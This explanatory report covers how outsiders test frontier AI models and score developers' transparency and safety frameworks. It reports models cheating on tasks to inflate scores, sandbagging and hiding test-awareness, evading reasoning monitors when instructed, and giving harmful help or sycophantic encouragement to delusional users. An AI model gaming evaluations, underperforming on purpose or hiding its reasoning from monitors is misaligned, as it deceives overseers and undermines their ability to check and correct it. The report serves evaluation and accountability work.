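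Some testers now get no time to test new models before release. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, but Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI, by contrast, has gained access by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had run more than 40 evaluations. Some of the models it evaluated were unreleased, and developers supplied versions with weaker safeguards.

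### What developers say about their outside testers

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers about outside testing. OpenAI named nine testers for GPT-5, including two government institutes and a team from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks, and some testers received a model without refusal training or filters.

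Google DeepMind gave outside testers between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name the testers. They saw only the model's outputs, with the filters off, and Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. In July, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing of the model covered by the institute's survey. Later in the year, xAI said outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, but it did not name them either. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named its tester as a research academy under China's industry ministry. The institute recorded no information for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

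The companies supplied these answers, and nobody can ask an unnamed tester to confirm them. A company's report of five weeks with an unnamed tester is therefore weaker evidence than METR's three weeks, which led to a public report.

### What can make a result wrong

Elicitation can change a score greatly. In the UK institute's hacking tests, performance improved by up to 59% when testers raised the limit on how much text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Performance was still improving at the higher limit, so even that score was a minimum. Tools can matter as much. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's tools.

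The tested model may also differ from the released one. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Anyone can test the public version afterwards, but its refusals and filters may hide the abilities that matter most. A developer could let assessors repeat a few key tests on the final model with its safeguards off.

Models can raise their scores by cheating, and this has become harder to correct for. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR's staff confirmed that 14 were cheating. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the model's estimated time horizon by about an hour. Seven months later, counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as successes changed its estimate more than twentyfold.

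A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag by letting it learn that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples and in none of the samples without that incentive.

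A model that voices less suspicion of being tested is not necessarily less aware of it. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol explicitly voiced such suspicion in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo could not tell whether the newer model was less aware of being tested or whether its awareness was less visible. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. METR (2026) thought this might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment.

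Testers can look for sandbagging in a model's reasoning, but they will miss some of it. METR tested its monitor on artificial examples and caught 79% of them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to evade its monitors. This makes a transcript with no signs of sandbagging less reassuring, though it does not show that the model sandbags without being instructed to.

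Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. METR found that AI agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. METR therefore treats its test scores as a rough upper limit on what agents can do in practice. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

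Tests of a model's behaviour can understate risk, because the model might behave worse in situations the testers did not imagine. The UK institute found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but it warned that its scenarios were limited and that the model sometimes identified them as tests.

### OpenAI's advice on testing agents

Testers of early chatbots could send a question and grade the answer. An agent works through many steps, so its score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends choosing the harness according to the claim the test is meant to support.

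To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers should use the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. METR's time horizon is this kind of test. To test safeguards, they should use the best attack the expected adversary could mount, including any software built for the attack. The same model can need three different setups, and a fair comparison may understate what each model can do.

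OpenAI also wants reports to state the exact system tested, the budget, and the checks for cheating, refusals and sandbagging. Testers should look for broken tasks and for contamination, where the model has seen the answers in training or can find them online. Where possible, they should report the cost of each success. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts at $50 each, a success costs about $1,000.

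OpenAI asks testers of its models to run at least a baseline with Codex. METR's poor results with Codex show why testers should run more than that baseline. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but most of its advice would make it harder for a developer to present a weak test as evidence of safety.

The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults, because OpenAI had detected and disclosed them. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that the models had learned to evade detection. It believes assessors could not check this with ordinary pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

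That problem arose within three months. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra may well be better aligned, as OpenAI concludes from a wider set of tests, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence of this when the model's reasoning gives monitors less information.

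### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers have the staff and experience that many outside testers lack. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. All the models were already public, so this was not pre-release testing, but each company relaxed some filters for the other's tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's own, and Claude also scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with things such as recipes for drugs and bombs, usually after a simple direct request. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. All the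 models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and some eventually encouraged users who appeared to have delusions.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, which helped them avoid false statements but made them less useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best in tests for scheming.

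Neither company considered the scores precise enough to rank the models. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. For one of OpenAI's tests, its red-teamers had developed the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, so the prompts may have missed weaknesses in Claude.

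Rivals also have commercial reasons to find fault with each other, or to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. They can also withdraw access. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew the special access shortly after the tests, following a dispute over its terms of use.

The exercise gave both companies new evidence. OpenAI said the results largely matched its existing research priorities, while Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models. But Bowman and colleagues found that such close coordination took a lot of resources, and they expected it to remain a small part of their work. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run would reach more developers. However, published tests can end up in a model's training data, which is why, in its playbook, OpenAI prefers private or newly written tasks.

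## Transparency reports and how outsiders check them

Outsiders without special access to a model can still check what its developer publishes about it. Some examine whether a report describes tests in enough detail for readers to judge them. Others score companies on how much they disclose. Most of these disclosures are voluntary, though new laws require some.

### What system cards and risk reports contain

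Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers dangerous abilities, responses to harmful requests, the behaviour of agents, alignment and ordinary performance. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

In a risk report, Anthropic assesses all its models together and explains how their abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's protections relate to one another. It publishes these reports on a separate schedule and states in each new system card whether the model changes the latest assessment. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low" because incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain. In September, it decided that Mythos 5.1 did not change that rating.

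### The details that give a score its meaning

GPT-6 Astra answered 55.78% of the questions in a virology test correctly, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 human experts. Without this human baseline, the model's score would look mediocre. OpenAI includes the baseline in its system card, along with most of the other details a reader needs.

One of these is the threat that the test is a proxy for. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill would hold back novices trying to make a known biological weapon, so its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong.

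The version of the model matters because refusals can lower a score. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some dangerous requests, and its virology score rises to 63.11% if refusals count as correct answers. In a test of practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, the same adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI's danger threshold for that test was 80%, so Astra exceeded it only when refusals counted as correct. Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's abilities.

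Readers can use the number of questions to estimate how much luck could have affected the score. With 322 questions, as in the virology test, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. With 33 questions, it would be about 17 points for a model that got half of them right.

Finally, readers need to know which result would have counted as dangerous. For the virology test, OpenAI's threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert who outperforms 80% of other experts.

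### How three reports from 2025 compared with STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned such requirements into a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological dangers. Besides the details above, developers should report how they graded the answers, how many times they ran the test, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation.

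*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the reporting independently before the group settled disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

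For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report gave some of the required information, and for eight of these, at least one gave all or most of it. Reporting on any single test was much less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for one with long answers about biological risks. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

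The companies often left out different information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favoured Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

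The choice of test version can also hide progress. OpenAI used a form of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

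All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question with a sample answer, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, had a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published too little about such tests for a useful comparison, or had published no report on their main model. The results therefore probably make the industry look better than it was in spring 2025.

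### What had changed by September 2026

The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 both include the virology test. The table compares how the two companies reported it.

| Detail | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice making a known biological threat | A person with basic technical training making a known weapon |
| Version tested | Astra with its refusal training, plus a score that counts refusals as correct | Several snapshots, with some scores in this group of tests from an earlier one without safeguards |
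| Elicitation | A general statement about prompts and supporting software | An update to support the model's thinking and effort settings |
| Sample | 322 questions | A reference to earlier system cards for details of the test |
| Human baseline | Expert average of 22.1% | Expert average of 22.1% |
| Score of concern | 31% | 22.1% |
| Result | 55.78%, or 63.11% with the adjustment | 58% |

Both companies now give a human baseline and a threshold for concern on this test, and OpenAI has adopted the harder format. Their thresholds differ, which doesn't affect the assessment of these two models but would affect that of a model that scored 25%.

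Anthropic also disclosed that updating its test software had reversed the order of two older models. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 59% to 56% with the old software and trailed it 55% to 59% with the new. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and the reversal shows why a gap of a few points proves little about how two models compare.

Elicitation was among the weakest areas in 2025, but reporting on it has since improved for some tests. Anthropic states that each model in its test on designing RNA sequences had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, a million tokens and eight attempts. It compares the results with those of 57 people who had up to three hours. OpenAI disclosed that the name of a software variable in a test it was retiring had let some unfinished versions of the model infer how many correct answers each question had.

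Two of Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5.1 are hard to reconcile. Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in one section on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says that several scores come from an earlier snapshot, because refusals would otherwise have lowered them.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell what would have changed Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons. Anthropic used two relevant automated tests. On one, which involves predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble, Mythos 5.1 passed the benchmark of notable capability. On the other, the RNA test, it passed the lower of two benchmarks by outscoring three quarters of the human participants, but did not pass the higher one, the best participant's score. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts such work requires, mainly because expert red-teamers found its ideas unoriginal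 and its judgement poor. That conclusion may be right, since Anthropic treats the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence, but an outsider can check a score more easily than an overall judgement. OpenAI set numerical thresholds for four tests of a similar danger, and Astra crossed none of them. However, OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

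### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

STREAM covers one kind of test, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosures on topics ranging from training data to customers. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use and effects. The index measures openness rather than how well a company manages risk.

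The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their own disclosures. They compiled reports on six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search and checking its findings by hand. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

Companies could correct mistakes or disclose more information. Each had a week to make an initial response, and many went on to argue their case in emails and meetings. These exchanges raised the average score by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, although some of that effort gives the public new information.

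IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests, and no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

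The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not comparable because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added new companies. They still describe the fall as a loss of transparency. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

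### One item from OpenAI's report

Indicator 50 concerns outsiders who evaluated a model before its release. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, contains the evidence for o3. It names the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security group Pattern Labs, but OpenAI scored zero on the indicator.

To earn the point, a developer must also disclose any payments and the terms of the work, such as who controls publication. The researchers provide a sample answer in which METR decides what to publish, the developer sees the results first, and neither pays the other. OpenAI had not disclosed such terms. It submitted the same text for the next indicator, on parties contracted to evaluate risks, and received the point for that one.

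A developer can also earn the point for indicator 50 by disclosing that no outsider evaluated its model. OpenAI, which had five outside assessors, therefore scored lower on this indicator than a company that disclosed having none would have. This is defensible in a measure of transparency, but the score does not measure safety. Stanford CRFM also gave OpenAI a point for publishing numerical results on o3's risks, although the virology result in the same system card obscured o3's improvement over o1.

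### What assessors leave out of their own reports

Assessors need to report their own circumstances too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that assessors justify their methods, state their assumptions and acknowledge their limitations in every evaluation report. It also lists six kinds of context: who the assessors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Assessors could put this context in a separate document or add it to an existing report.

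Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside assessors from 2023 to early 2025, giving up to two points for each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the assessors examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for access and resources. They averaged 0.15 for how assessors were chosen and paid, which the researchers call integrity. Only three reports, all by the developers Google and Cohere, scored above zero on integrity. Every report by METR, Apollo and the UK institute scored zero on it.

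This was a serious gap, because readers would want to know whether an assessor depended on the developer for money or had only a few days with the model. Some assessors have since become more open about access. In its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, METR disclosed when it received the models and much of what OpenAI told it.

The scores measure how fully people report their work, not how good the work is. An assessor who had no independent review, but said so and justified it, would get full marks for that item. McCaslin and colleagues likewise designed STREAM to judge reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing an easy test. Readers could at least see that the test was easy, but they could detect false results less easily. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

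### When a developer has good reason to withhold

Developers have legitimate reasons to leave out some details, such as the risk of enabling misuse or contaminating a test. Other reasons mainly protect the company. Prompting methods may be commercially valuable, details of training data could be used in copyright lawsuits, and admitting risks could lead to claims for damages. One company told Wan and colleagues that this kind of transparency did not suit firms that sell to businesses, but the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

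Developers can often publish part of the information safely. Reed and colleagues suggest giving one example question with any pathogen's name removed. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models' weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend confidential review for details too sensitive to publish. The developer gives the full information to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement about it. Reed and colleagues counted such a statement as meeting the standard.

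Anthropic bases its view that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed its threshold for automated AI research partly on internal measures, which it says show no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. It redacted many of these measures from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. An outside reviewer with the full version could check whether they support the conclusion, but the public would still need to know what the reviewer saw and who paid for the review.

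## Scoring governance programmes from public evidence

Stanford's transparency index measures how much companies publish. Other outsiders use published material to judge how well companies manage risk, without access to their models, internal records or staff.

### From criteria to a score

Scorers first choose criteria, such as whether a company has an executive in charge of AI risk. They either give each criterion a fixed weight or let the graders decide how much it matters. They then gather evidence from safety frameworks, system cards and company websites, and sometimes from news reports and surveys of the companies. Graders compare this evidence with the criteria and award marks, which the scorers combine into a total for each company.

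Some scorers also let companies correct errors. Stanford's researchers did this before finalising their scores. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies before grading them and gives a contact address for corrections afterwards. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, publishes a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so a company can point to the passage it thinks the graders misread.

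### Scores for the White House commitments

The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 were required to disclose little about how they kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored those 15 companies and Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed in 75.6% of cases. The whole group settled the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, one included "protecting children" without specifying how.

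OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53%. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17% in one part of the study and 23% in another. The two averages differ only because Palantir scored zero in the first part and full marks in the second.

A company could have kept a promise and still scored zero if Wang and colleagues found no public proof of it. A point could also mean little. Fourteen companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 had models that produced either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child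 sexual exploitation.

### Twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined only one kind of document but in much more detail. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

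- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the work.

One grader at SaferAI scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The graders gave each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, with lower scores for phrases such as "may consider".

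Meta's score of 27% on the second dimension shows how the marks combine. One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent. It scored 10% and 0% on two stricter versions that require probabilities and numbers, so its average for the three was 28%. It scored nothing for explaining how it chose its limits, which counts for a fifth of the marks on risk tolerance, so its risk tolerance score fell to 22%. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the dimension, and measurable thresholds, on which Meta scored 29%, make up the rest.

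| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
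| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and the industries they borrowed from have had decades to develop their methods. It is fairer to compare the scores with what AI companies have already promised. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

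The gap between the median company and one that combined the best practices is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined score would be 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could copy. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

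Some basic areas scored among the lowest. Nine companies scored zero for trying to discover unfamiliar kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. None reached 25% for setting a risk tolerance. The median score for measures against loss of control over AI was 6%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. All 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which should concern anyone who relies on them.

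SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a framework written with help from the scorers' organisation is likely to suit their criteria. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because in February 2026 the company replaced the framework they assessed.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, covering their conduct as well as their documents. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company publications, other organisations' test results, news reports and answers to a survey.

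Seven people assigned the grades. Five are university researchers in computer science or machine learning: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur is president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each grader covered only the domains that matched their expertise, used written descriptions of what an A, B, C, D or F means, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

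| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
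| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some small differences look larger as letter grades. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The report gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage. Anthropic was similarly close to a B-, which starts at 2.7.

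The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Six companies received an F, and the graders found no explicit strategy even at the top three. They found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds.

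### When weights decide the ranking

Suppose company A scores 60 on risk analysis and 20 on governance, while company B scores 40 and 45. If the two subjects count equally, B leads by 42.5 to 40. If risk analysis has a weight of 0.7 and governance 0.3, A leads by 48 to 41.5. A overtakes B once risk analysis counts for more than about 56% of the total, although neither company's practices have changed.

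The way scores are weighted can change which company ranks higher. In the study of White House commitments, Google leads Microsoft 77% to 73% if every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads 74% to 72% if every commitment does. One reason is that Microsoft did better on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, a commitment with two indicators, while Google did better on public reporting, which has seven.

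Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's study depends on governance, where Anthropic scored 14 points higher. If governance made up less than about 19% of the total score instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions weighted equally, OpenAI would rank first. If governance did not count at all, Meta and Google DeepMind would overtake G42.

Large gaps between companies' scores are more reliable than small ones. Anthropic received a higher grade than Meta in all six domains of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, so no weighting of the domains could put Meta ahead. Readers cannot check the weights within each domain, because the graders chose these themselves and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

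The choice of evidence also affects how developers rank. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on subjects such as monitoring models after release. The AI Safety Index, which also covers research, testing and conduct, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both results could be right, since they measure different things. But the two assessments are not fully independent, because the index's grades for safety frameworks drew on SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

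### Policies on paper

Graders who read only a company's policies can't tell whether its staff follow them. For example, xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a system card. A company with careful practices that it has never written down would score badly. Even a clear and faithfully followed policy could be a poor one. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment exists, not whether it would work, so a company can earn marks for a danger threshold that is far too high.

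The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses news reports and lawsuits to assess some of what companies do in practice. Its graders thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of Meta. The institute still has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it cannot judge how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this.

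Companies may also write their policies to suit the scorers. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its future score "with relatively modest effort". Some would change how a company works, such as ending OpenAI leaders' power to override its safety advisers. Others, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, could produce a document without changing much in practice. Ambitious promises may also be easier for companies that don't expect to have to act on them soon. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in AI capabilities.

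California law gives large developers a reason to avoid the firm promises that SaferAI's criteria reward, because the state can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Under those criteria, a company that makes a firm promise and breaks it could outscore one that promises little and does what it says.

### Missing answers and graders' opinions

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the AI Safety Index survey, and they took the bottom four places. Not answering may have lowered their grades, because answering is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give graders evidence they would not otherwise have. Meta, for example, keeps its full whistleblowing policy private but described it in the survey.

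However, xAI's failure to respond does not fully explain why its score fell from 1.23 in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65 a year later. The company had responded for earlier editions but not for the later one, and graders also cited reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors, as well as large gaps in its testing.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises its approach, which is to release its models' weights so that customers can add their own controls. Some indicators probably do fit such companies badly, since a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised to do so at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the graders found that it still had not.

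The graders' opinions are another possible source of bias. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several graders share its concerns. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could manage its current models well and still disagree with that policy. The effect on its grade is probably small, because this indicator would make up a sixtieth of the total if all ten in its domain counted equally.

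If the graders are generally pessimistic about AI companies, that might lower every grade without changing the order, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the finding that no company deserves better than a C+. The institute publishes its evidence and many of the graders' comments, which helps readers form their own view. It could also publish the range of grades in each domain, without naming the graders, to show how much they disagreed.

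### Scoring without permission

Assessors can score a developer's published safety framework even if the developer refuses to let them test its models. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the institute contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a survey response. It still graded the company. Scorers can also cover many companies at once, whereas outside testers usually examine one developer's model under terms agreed with that developer.

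Repeated scoring can reveal changes that companies do not advertise. Stelling and colleagues compared successive frameworks from two companies during 2025. xAI's later version dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety arguments through red-teaming, but its later version says only that it may update them if monitoring makes this necessary. That version also no longer names the three councils that oversaw the process. The companies' practices may not have changed, but outsiders now have fewer firm commitments to hold them to. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

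Overall scores are a less precise way to track change. Six of the seven companies in both the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index improved their scores, by 0.02 to 0.26 points. Over the same period, the graders found that leading companies were retreating from their promises. The grading panel and some indicators also changed, so the small rises are weak evidence that companies became safer.

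It is also unclear how much the scores influence companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he has an interest in saying so. A 2024 study by Kogen, which Wang and colleagues cite, looked at an older index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This suggests that scores can help outsiders put pressure on companies, but not that the companies then behave better.

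For some criteria, the next step is to check whether a company has done what it promised. G42 scored 90% for external audit because its framework commits the company to one every year. Checking whether those audits take place and what they cover would require access to non-public records.

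## Reviewing a company's own risk assessment and compliance

Reviewers who see confidential material can check more than people who score public documents. Some judge whether a developer's tests and arguments support its conclusion about risk, while others assess whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

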